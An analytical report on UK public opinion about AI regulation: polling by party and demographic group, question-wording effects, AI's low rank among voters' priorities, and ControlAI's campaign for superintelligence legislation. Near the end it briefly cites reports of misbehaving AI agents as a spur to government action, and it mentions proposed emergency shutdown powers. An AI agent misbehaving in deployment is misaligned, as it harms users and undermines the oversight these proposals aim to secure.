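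NatCen's press release, *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), overstated the role of politics when it described attitudes to AI as "strongly influenced" by political values. Politics, age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skill together explained 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition, 9% for welfare assessment and at most 5% for any other use. People with similar politics and backgrounds therefore disagree a great deal about AI. The analysis also left out sex, which might account for some of the apparent effect of politics.

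76% of the left and 70% of the right said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, as did 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. The six-point gap between left and right is larger than the margin of error of about four points, and a small difference remained after the researchers controlled for other traits, although the chapter's summary calls support "equally high" on both sides. American studies cited in the chapter found that conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed government oversight of it. The British right sees less risk in most uses than the left does, but is nearly as keen on laws.

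### How party supporters differ

Party differences are wider when a question is about money or corporate power. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 47% supported a tax on work done by AI instead of humans and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among 2024 Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters. Conservative voters favoured the tax by 38% to 27%. Voters for Reform UK, the right-wing party that came third in votes in 2024, were almost evenly split, with 34% in favour and 31% against.

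This divide is real, but it probably reflects attitudes to tax as much as attitudes to AI. Someone who had never thought about taxing AI could still answer based on their view of business taxes in general.

The table shows the tax question alongside four others. Two of them are about the power of large companies and the very rich, not AI. A dash means the published account gives no figure.

| View | Conservative | Labour | Liberal Democrat | Reform UK | Green |
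|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a tax on work done by AI (YouGov, 2026) | 38% | 55–58% | 55–58% | 34% | 55–58% |
| Enforcement of laws on Big Tech is too relaxed (YouGov, August 2025) | 39% | 56% | 54% | 35% | 63% |
| Rein in the power of billionaires, as opposed to supporting business (Diffusion, December 2025) | 47% | 62% | – | 55% | 90% |
| AI is an important issue for public policy (ControlAI, October 2023) | 63% | 73% | – | – | – |
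| Little or no trust in technology chief executives on AI (ControlAI, October 2023) | 78% | 81% | 83% | – | – |

The second row comes from YouGov's *Tax Justice Survey Results* (2025). On both that question and the AI tax, Reform voters were close to Conservatives and far from everyone else, but on billionaires they were closer to Labour. Diffusion, which grouped people by their voting intention in December 2025, concluded that attacking "billionaire tech power" would appeal to both Green and Reform supporters. That may be true, but the question did not mention AI, so it cannot show whether Reform supporters would back a particular AI law presented that way.

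### Is AI a partisan issue?

ControlAI claimed in 2023 that opinion on AI policy was "not polarised along party political lines". Its poll supports the claim for the questions asked. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted policy to stop AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. Support for a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI was higher among people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%), although Leave voters might have been expected to be warier of treaties.

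Support for that treaty was 60% in the whole sample, so people who hadn't voted in the referendum must have been less supportive than either Leave or Remain voters. The same is true of a global AI watchdog, which had the support of 85% of Remain voters, 81% of Leave voters and 78% of the whole sample. Some non-voters were too young to vote in 2016. On these questions, the gap between voters and non-voters may be wider than any gap between the parties.

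The claim is partly out of date because ControlAI gave no figures for voters of Reform or the Greens, the two parties that have since gained the most support. ControlAI's summary of its January 2025 poll has no party breakdown.

Diffusion's survey partly fills the gap. In it, 23% of adults supported Reform, and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines to stronger laws. Even if that entire 10% had supported Reform, they would have made up only about 43% of the party's supporters. So most Reform supporters did not choose the voluntary approach, and the real share who did was probably much lower than 43%.

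Supporters of all the main parties seem to share some broad goals, including safe AI and some public control over AI companies. They disagree more about who should pay, and about which public bodies should use AI and on whom. Opinion also divides over health data. Diffusion found that people still loyal to Labour tended to favour sharing anonymised NHS records with companies, while those who had left the party tended to oppose it.

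Diffusion goes further and argues that trust in government decides where worried voters go, with the distrustful moving to Reform and the rest to the Greens. Its own figures give this little support:

| Region | No trust at all in government to control AI | Rise in Reform's support since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | 11 points |
| North East | 62% | 14 points |
| Scotland | 51% | 21 points |
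| London | 34% | 7 points |

London fits the theory, but in the other three regions Reform gained most where distrust was lowest. The Alarmed Populists, the most distrustful of Diffusion's six groups, also split almost evenly between the Greens (28%) and Reform (25%).

Politicians could still make AI more partisan, although the public argument reported in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* was mostly within the left. Tony Blair urged ministers to put AI at the centre of economic policy, and Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, argued that democracies risked falling behind if they did not embrace it. Zack Polanski of the Greens questioned Blair's links to technology companies. The accompanying poll found that Labour voters used AI assistants more than other major parties' voters did, but were also among the strongest supporters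 of the AI tax.

### Age matters more for use than for worry

In the government's random-address survey of 2025–26, DSIT found that at least 75% of people in every age group under 45 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 18% of those aged 75 to 84 and 8% of those aged 85 and over. Concern about harmful AI-generated content varied much less by age. Among people aged 16 to 19, 77% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 75% of those aged 85 and over, although 38% of the teenagers were very concerned, compared with 52% of the oldest group.

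General concern about AI rises somewhat with age. Diffusion found that 63% of people aged 18 to 24 and 78% of those aged 55 and over were more concerned than excited about AI's future, though the figure was lowest, at 58%, among those aged 35 to 44. The Office for National Statistics found no age difference in June 2026 when it asked whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Both results can be right, because an older person may feel little excitement about AI without thinking it more dangerous than a younger person does.

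Age also affects which uses people welcome. After allowing for politics and other traits, Sippy and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over were more favourable to cancer detection and police facial recognition than the youngest adults were, but less favourable to large language models and robotic care assistants. This is probably because the age groups hope for different benefits. In DSIT's survey, people aged 25 to 54 most often named saving time as a benefit of AI, those aged 65 to 74 named tackling crime, and those aged 75 to 84 named medical diagnosis and treatment.

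Young people are a little less supportive of close AI regulation. King's College London found that 57% of people aged 16 to 29 wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development, compared with 66% of the whole public. It also found that 22% of the young group preferred the fastest possible development, compared with 13% overall. NatCen found that the preference for humans to make and explain decisions increased with age.

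### Women and men

King's College London found in April 2026 that 33% of men and 23% of women thought AI was positive for the UK, and 30% of men and 18% of women thought it was positive for humanity. Among university students, 58% of men and 38% of women thought it was positive for the UK. Students are similar in age and education, so those factors can't explain much of the gap among them.

In the Diffusion survey, women were also ten points more likely than men to be concerned about AI's future. The widest gap on any particular risk was over children's safety, which worried 65% of women and 51% of men. King's College London found that 56% of mothers with children under 30 were worried about how AI would affect their child's career, compared with 43% of fathers.

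The gap between men and women may have several causes. Men are more likely to work in technology and to follow science, and DSIT found that 37% of men and 20% of women felt connected to science. Women are also the main targets of sexual deepfakes, and in the Diffusion survey 82% of women were worried about deepfakes, compared with 73% of men. Neither of these explains why the gap is widest over children.

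After its tax question, YouGov had an AI agent interview respondents about how AI would change the UK over ten years. Women more often talked about education and relationships, and men about economic inequality, which suggests that their worries may partly differ. YouGov published quotations but no counts, so the size of these differences is unknown.

### Class, income, education and digital skill

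Social grade, the pollsters' measure of class, is a poor guide to concern about AI. Among Diffusion's six groups, 81% of the Pragmatic Sceptics and 83% of the Disengaged Traditionalists were concerned about AI's future. But 72% of the Sceptics were middle class (ABC1) and 82% had used AI, compared with 48% and 31% of the Traditionalists. Diffusion used concern to form the groups, so this comparison cannot measure the effect of class, but it shows that people with very different jobs and experience of AI can be equally worried. Two-thirds of the Traditionalists were also over 55, so some of the apparent effect of class is due to age.

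Income has a clearer effect. Sippy and colleagues found that people on low incomes were more concerned about all eight uses of AI and saw less benefit in them. The income gap in net scores was widest for welfare assessment, even after the researchers controlled for politics and education. People who might have to claim benefits have more to lose if the software makes a mistake.

Poorer people were less likely to say laws would make them comfortable with AI. The odds of choosing laws were about 1.7 times as high among people with household incomes above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, as among those with lower incomes. The odds ratio was about the same between people with and without basic digital skills. A ratio of 1.7 would mean, for example, that roughly 74% of one group chose laws and 62% of the other did.

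This does not show that poorer or less digitally skilled people want fewer rules. They may doubt that a law would protect them, or they may have ticked fewer boxes in general, since both groups were also less likely to choose a regulator's approval. The figures also do not quite establish the researchers' conclusion that income and digital skill predict attitudes to regulation better than politics does. The income effect is the difference between people above and below a single threshold, while the politics effect is the difference associated with one point on a five-point scale.

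AI use differs more by education than by most other characteristics. In DSIT's survey, 75% of people with degrees had used generative AI recently, compared with 48% of those with other qualifications and 19% of those with none. The gap in worry was much smaller, with Diffusion finding that 63% of graduates and 72% of non-graduates were concerned about AI's future. Graduates' jobs may explain why they use AI more but are still uneasy. King's College London found that 49% of graduate workers thought AI could already do at least some of their work as well as they could, compared with 33% of other workers.

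### Ethnicity

Black and Asian people are more favourable than others to some uses of AI and less favourable to police facial recognition. After controlling for age, income, education, digital skill and politics, Sippy and colleagues found that the net score for large language models was about 0.7 higher among Black people, and about 0.3 higher among Asian people, than among people who were neither Black nor Asian. For facial recognition, both groups' net scores were nearly 0.4 lower. The researchers link the lower scores to evidence that facial recognition systems are biased against people from minority ethnic groups. Experience of policing may also matter, because respondents were judging the police as well as the software.

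Diffusion similarly found that 80% of people from ethnic minorities had used AI tools, compared with 57% of White British people, and that 30% were excited about AI, compared with 17%. These figures are not adjusted for age or location. People from ethnic minorities are younger on average and more likely to live in London, where use of AI is highest, so part of the gap would exist even if ethnicity made no difference.

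One of Diffusion's comparisons looks wrong. It reports that 87% of White British people and 72% of people from ethnic minorities were concerned about deepfakes, but its figure for everyone was 77%. All three figures could be right only if White British people were about a third of the population.

### Why small groups mislead

A national poll can contain very few supporters of a smaller party. Of the roughly 1,430 respondents to a January 2026 poll on AI, about 8% had voted Reform and 5% Green (Verian, 2026), or roughly 115 and 70 people. The margin of error on a result near 50% is about nine points for the Reform voters and 12 for the Green voters, before accounting for weighting.

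A party table also leaves out everyone who didn't vote. Non-voters were 27% of Verian's respondents but 46% of the population it wanted to represent, so Verian counted the average non-voter as 1.7 people. Non-voters who are willing to answer surveys may differ from those who aren't.

Comparing many groups can also produce false differences. The table in YouGov's survey on Big Tech covers 23 subgroups. If none of them really differed from everyone else, about one would appear to by chance, and a reader looking for something interesting is likely to notice that one.

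Some published differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Diffusion calls it counterintuitive that parents of children under 18 were less worried than other people about AI's threat to children (38% against 41%). With Diffusion's sample size, a three-point difference is within the margin of error however many respondents were parents.

Recruiting extra people from small groups makes differences between groups easier to detect. The 2024 Ada Lovelace and Turing survey did this for people who were Black or Asian, had low incomes or had few digital skills. It found an 18-point gap between Black people and the whole public in concern about police facial recognition, which would have been barely distinguishable from chance with only the 45 or so Black respondents of 2022. But extra recruitment does not correct for who agrees to join a panel, and the 2024 survey's 198 Black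 respondents are still too few to compare smaller groups, such as young and old Black women.

### Where the groups agree

The best evidence that groups agree comes from large samples, because small ones can hide real differences. King's College London surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of three groups and found that 69% of the public, 69% of people aged 16 to 29 and 68% of students were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. The figure for employers, from a smaller sample, was 63%. In DSIT's much larger survey, at least three-quarters of every age group were concerned about harmful AI-generated content.

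YouGov found in December 2025 that people of all ages were worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity, although younger people were more open to the technology.

Employers agreed with the public about regulation even though they have more to gain from rapid adoption. In the King's College London study, 66% of both groups wanted AI companies closely regulated, even if that slowed innovation. Employers were more likely than the public to prefer the fastest possible development (29% compared with 13%), but only because so few of them were undecided.

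## How firm are these opinions, and do they affect policy?

Britons' support for some regulation of AI holds up well when tested. Their views on particular measures are less firm, and hardly anyone names AI as one of the country's main problems. There is little sign that polls have changed government policy.

Sceptics have reasons to doubt that the large majorities for AI laws reflect firm opinions. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read out, and few know the institutions and proposals named in the questions. Sponsors also choose the wording. Someone who backs a law in a survey may care about it far less than about the cost of living or the NHS.

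### Do people agree with anything?

In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics gave people two lists, one of ways AI could improve their lives and one of ways it could harm them, and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 7% saw no possible harm, while 41% saw no possible benefit. People who tick boxes out of habit would have done so on both lists, so that habit cannot explain the gap. But some of the harms, such as fake news, may have been easier to picture than the benefits.

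The same survey asked which tasks people would trust AI to carry out. Customer service was the most popular, chosen by 27%, while 4% chose decision-making in government. About a third (32%) would not trust AI with any task, but this is weaker evidence of distrust because ticking nothing is also the quickest way to get through a long list.

People turn down AI policies that go too far for them. The 2024 survey by Public First let people reject a policy or say that it might become necessary later. Majorities wanted ten different measures straight away, but only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, and 40% called that a bad idea.

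However, 56% in that survey also agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Since 68% wanted companies to disclose details of their models and safety testing, at least 24% must have held both views. A person can want one law now and caution about others, but the tendency to agree with survey statements can also help opponents of regulation, because industry lobbyists could quote the 56% as easily as campaigners could quote the 68%.

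### How much do people know about frontier AI?

Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. When Public First told people this in 2024, 40% said they had not known. The true figure may have been higher, since some people don't like to admit ignorance. Only 31% were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked. Many thought the models were best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic, which at the time was almost the reverse of the truth.

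No later British survey seems to have repeated the question about the companies' goal. Public First finished interviewing before the prime minister called the 2024 election, and superintelligence has had a great deal of publicity since, so more people probably know the goal now. But in June 2026, 33% of adults told the Office for National Statistics that they had not knowingly used AI in the past year. No pollster appears to have measured how many people have heard of AISI.

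This ignorance matters more when people are asked to choose between a licence and a register, or between AISI and a new regulator, because those choices take some understanding of what each option would do. The answers are mostly guesses based on which option sounds safer. It matters less for the general question of whether someone should check a dangerous product before it goes on sale, since people need no technical knowledge to want that.

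Support for laws does not come mainly from people who know little about technology. In the 2024 Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, people with basic digital skills were more likely than those without to say that laws would make them comfortable with AI. People also admit to having no view on some subjects. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?*, a third of respondents neither supported nor opposed a tax on work done by AI.

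### How much does the wording matter?

If sponsors bend results, campaigners for regulation should get higher figures than sponsors who are wary of it. ControlAI and the Center for Data Innovation, the regulation-wary think tank behind the Public First survey, both asked about three similar measures:

| Measure | Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harm | 70% | 79% in 2023, 82% in 2025 |
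| Keep track of the computing power used for advanced AI | 63% | 76% in 2025 |
| Set up an international body to monitor AI | 68% | 78% in 2023 |

ControlAI's figures are nine to 13 points higher, as a sceptic would predict. But Public First let people say that a measure was unnecessary now but might be needed later, and that option alone could explain the gap. Well over half supported all three measures with either sponsor.

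The majority shrank much more when the question mentioned China. Public First asked people to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that slowed development and put countries such as China ahead. Responsible development led by only 43% to 39%, a lead no bigger than its margin of error. Public First then showed respondents arguments for each side, and they found both sets about equally persuasive. In the King's College London survey of 2026, which did not mention a rival country, 66% preferred close regulation and 13% preferred the fastest possible development.

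Rivalry with China may therefore be the most effective argument against strict rules. But the question described the UK building "the world's most powerful systems", when the leading developers are American and Chinese. The 39% might have answered differently if asked about rules on selling foreign models in Britain, which would not give China the lead.

Offering a middle answer also changes the results. In June 2026, pessimists about AI outnumbered optimists by almost three to one in the Office for National Statistics survey, where many people said the risks and benefits were equal. In that month's survey for King's College London, where nearly everyone chose a side, the ratio was only about three to two (52% to 34%). The surveys also used different samples, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the people in the middle, who seem to lean slightly towards the benefits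 when they have to choose.

A split-sample experiment, in which the pollster gives different wordings to random parts of one sample, is a cleaner test because only the wording varies. In Diffusion's experiment, mentioning reliance on American technology raised by ten points the share who thought it important for Britain to develop its own AI. That exceeds the margin of error on the difference, about 6.5 points after weighting, so the effect is real. It is also about as large as the gaps between ControlAI's results and Public First's. No published British experiment seems to have varied the wording of a question about a frontier AI law.

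A change in question wording can shift support by about ten points. A measure that 80% support and 10% oppose would still have a large majority after such a shift, but the 60% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI in ControlAI's polling could fall to about 50% with a less favourable question.

### Where does AI rank among the country's problems?

Every month Ipsos telephones about 1,000 adults in Great Britain and asks them to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any other important issues. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% mentioned AI or technology at all, the same share as council tax and local government. Immigration came top at 41%. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), five of 995 people named AI or technology as the single most important issue.

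The warnings and incidents of the autumn did not lift it near the top. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) lists the five biggest issues in November. The ONS surveyed 3,520 people between 7 October and 1 November:

| Issue | Ipsos, November 2026 | ONS, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation or the cost of living | 37% | 90% |
| Immigration | 37% | 59% |
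| The economy | 31% | 71% |
| Defence and foreign affairs | 18% | – |
| The NHS | 17% | 79% |

The ONS figures are much higher because the ONS lets people choose any number of issues from a list, while Ipsos asks them to name their own. AI was not among Ipsos' top five, so it was at 17% or lower, and the earlier figures suggest it was far lower. AI is not in the ONS bulletin's ranking either.

People can worry about a danger, and care how the government handles it, without naming it as an issue facing the country. In January 2026 only 1% mentioned nuclear weapons or nuclear war to Ipsos, fewer than mentioned AI, although about two-thirds had told YouGov a year earlier that nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Ipsos asks about issues facing Britain "today", so people will rarely mention a disaster that might happen in ten years.

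*UK Compass* makes a different case for AI's importance, arguing that it is already part of the issues voters care about most, through pricing algorithms, hiring software and the NHS. AI is used in these areas, but that affects politics only if voters make the connection. They seem most likely to make it with jobs, yet the share naming employment as an important issue did not rise during months of alarming news about AI. It was 54% in June and 51% in October.

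The same report also found that people who have left Labour since 2024 are more worried about AI than those who stayed. It concludes that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", but it does not show that this anxiety made them leave, and voters who leave a governing party are usually more pessimistic about most things. In an Ipsos poll a month after the report's fieldwork, fewer than one in 200 people named AI or technology as the country's most important issue.

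### What happens when people hear the evidence?

In a deliberative study, members of the public spend hours or days hearing from experts and questioning them before giving their views. This deals with the objection that poll respondents know too little. The British studies are small, and most concern everyday uses of AI.

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute held citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester. They asked jurors whether AI decisions should come with an explanation even if that made them less accurate. Jurors preferred accuracy in the medical examples, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 people to consider facial recognition and similar technologies. The group called for stronger laws and an independent oversight body.

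The People's Panel that followed the Bletchley Park summit also asked for binding rules, while most participants in Nesta's workshops ended up in favour of an AI tool for social workers. Learning more seems to make people more particular about which uses need which safeguards, rather than uniformly more hopeful or more fearful.

No published British study appears to have measured the same people's views on frontier AI before and after they heard the evidence, so it is unknown whether the 82% who supported compulsory testing by AISI would still support it after a day of hearing from its staff, the companies and their critics. The tests of knowledge and wording suggest that support for some legal check would last, but that opinion on the details would change.

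### From a poll to a bill

ControlAI released its second YouGov poll in February 2025, alongside a statement by 16 parliamentarians calling for binding regulation. ControlAI described the results as a "public mandate" for rules on the most capable systems. Labour's manifesto was a stronger basis for claiming a mandate than the poll, since voters had elected a government that promised such rules.

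ControlAI asks politicians to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which relies on that promise. The statement also cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives on the risk of extinction, and says superintelligent systems would compromise national security. It does not mention public opinion.

By December 2025 more than 100 politicians had backed the campaign, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025). Supporters included Baroness Kidron, who had led the fight over copyright. By 5 May 2026 the list had reached 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, about 6% of MPs and peers.

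Voters played a small part in the list's growth, according to the fullest account of it, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three staff contacted politicians without an introduction and held more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. The account comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, which commented on a draft, so its praise for the campaign deserves some skepticism. But they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of the emails.

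Supporters then moved from signing statements to proposing laws:

- On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, with a question that quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Parallel Parliament records.
- On 29 January Lord Hunt opened another, on an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support.
- On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to the cyber bill. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.
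- On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence.
- On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories of the September letter included 15 former ministers. The government replied that the bill, which Sobel had introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, was not the right approach. The rule gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

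Ministers' answers to Parliament dealt with considerations other than public opinion. In February 2026 Lord Leong told peers that the Starmer government would "legislate where necessary", but without stifling innovation or making the country less competitive (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). Kanishka Narayan used almost the same words in October, under a new prime minister. In September Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter to Burnham, asked what talks ministers were holding with other governments about regulating superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use and described AISI's work with its foreign counterparts, but did not mention what the public wanted.

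### Are ministers ignoring a clear majority?

Andrea Miotti, chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, accused AI firms of lobbying the British and American governments to stall regulation, CARE reported. The best evidence is in the government's own disclosures, which lgonza and a co-author analysed for October 2024 to December 2025. They counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, including 314 at DSIT. In DSIT's meetings on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across government.

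These figures show who had access but don't establish whether anyone changed a minister's mind. DSIT's job included attracting AI investment, so it would have met many companies even if it had been drafting a strict law. ControlAI had access too, and it briefed the prime minister's office and gave it a draft bill. But officials who hear mostly from developers will probably understand the developers' objections better than anyone else's.

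The opposing view is that a government has little reason to act on something that most people support but few care about. Ministers would win few votes by passing an AI law and lose few by dropping it. The law would also take up parliamentary time and might annoy the US government. Campaigners for the Climate Change Act applied much stronger pressure. In the campaign, which Friends of the Earth began in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI's subscribers sent about a twentieth as many messages, though the comparison is a little unfair because climate change was already a familiar cause by the time of that campaign.

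Ministers feel free to refuse legislation because AI is a low priority for voters, but that doesn't explain why they would want to refuse it. Few voters would punish them for passing a law, since opposition to most of the measures in ControlAI's 2023 poll was around 10%. When voters pay little attention, the groups that do, including companies, officials and other governments, have more influence. Ministers' stated reasons for holding back, such as AISI's access to American models and the limits of British jurisdiction, are the concerns of these groups, and a larger majority in the polls would not resolve them.

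The government acted on AI risk in the autumn of 2026, when the public still ranked the issue far below many others. Some of its actions resembled the campaigners' proposals. Sobel had proposed emergency powers over AI in the cyber bill in March, and by October ministers were considering whether to use that bill against loss of control. The September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and 11 weeks later the prime minister announced plans to do so, though to seek an agreement on safety rather than a ban. The campaign may have helped to bring these ideas to ministers' attention. But the G20 was an obvious place to seek an agreement, and reports of misbehaving agents and the warning from AISI's directors are likelier causes of the new urgency than the polls.

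Public concern about an issue can rise quickly, however. Concern about inflation rose seven points in a month in the November index. If an AI system caused serious harm in Britain, far more people might name AI as a problem, and a government that had not passed an AI law would face voters who had long said they wanted one.
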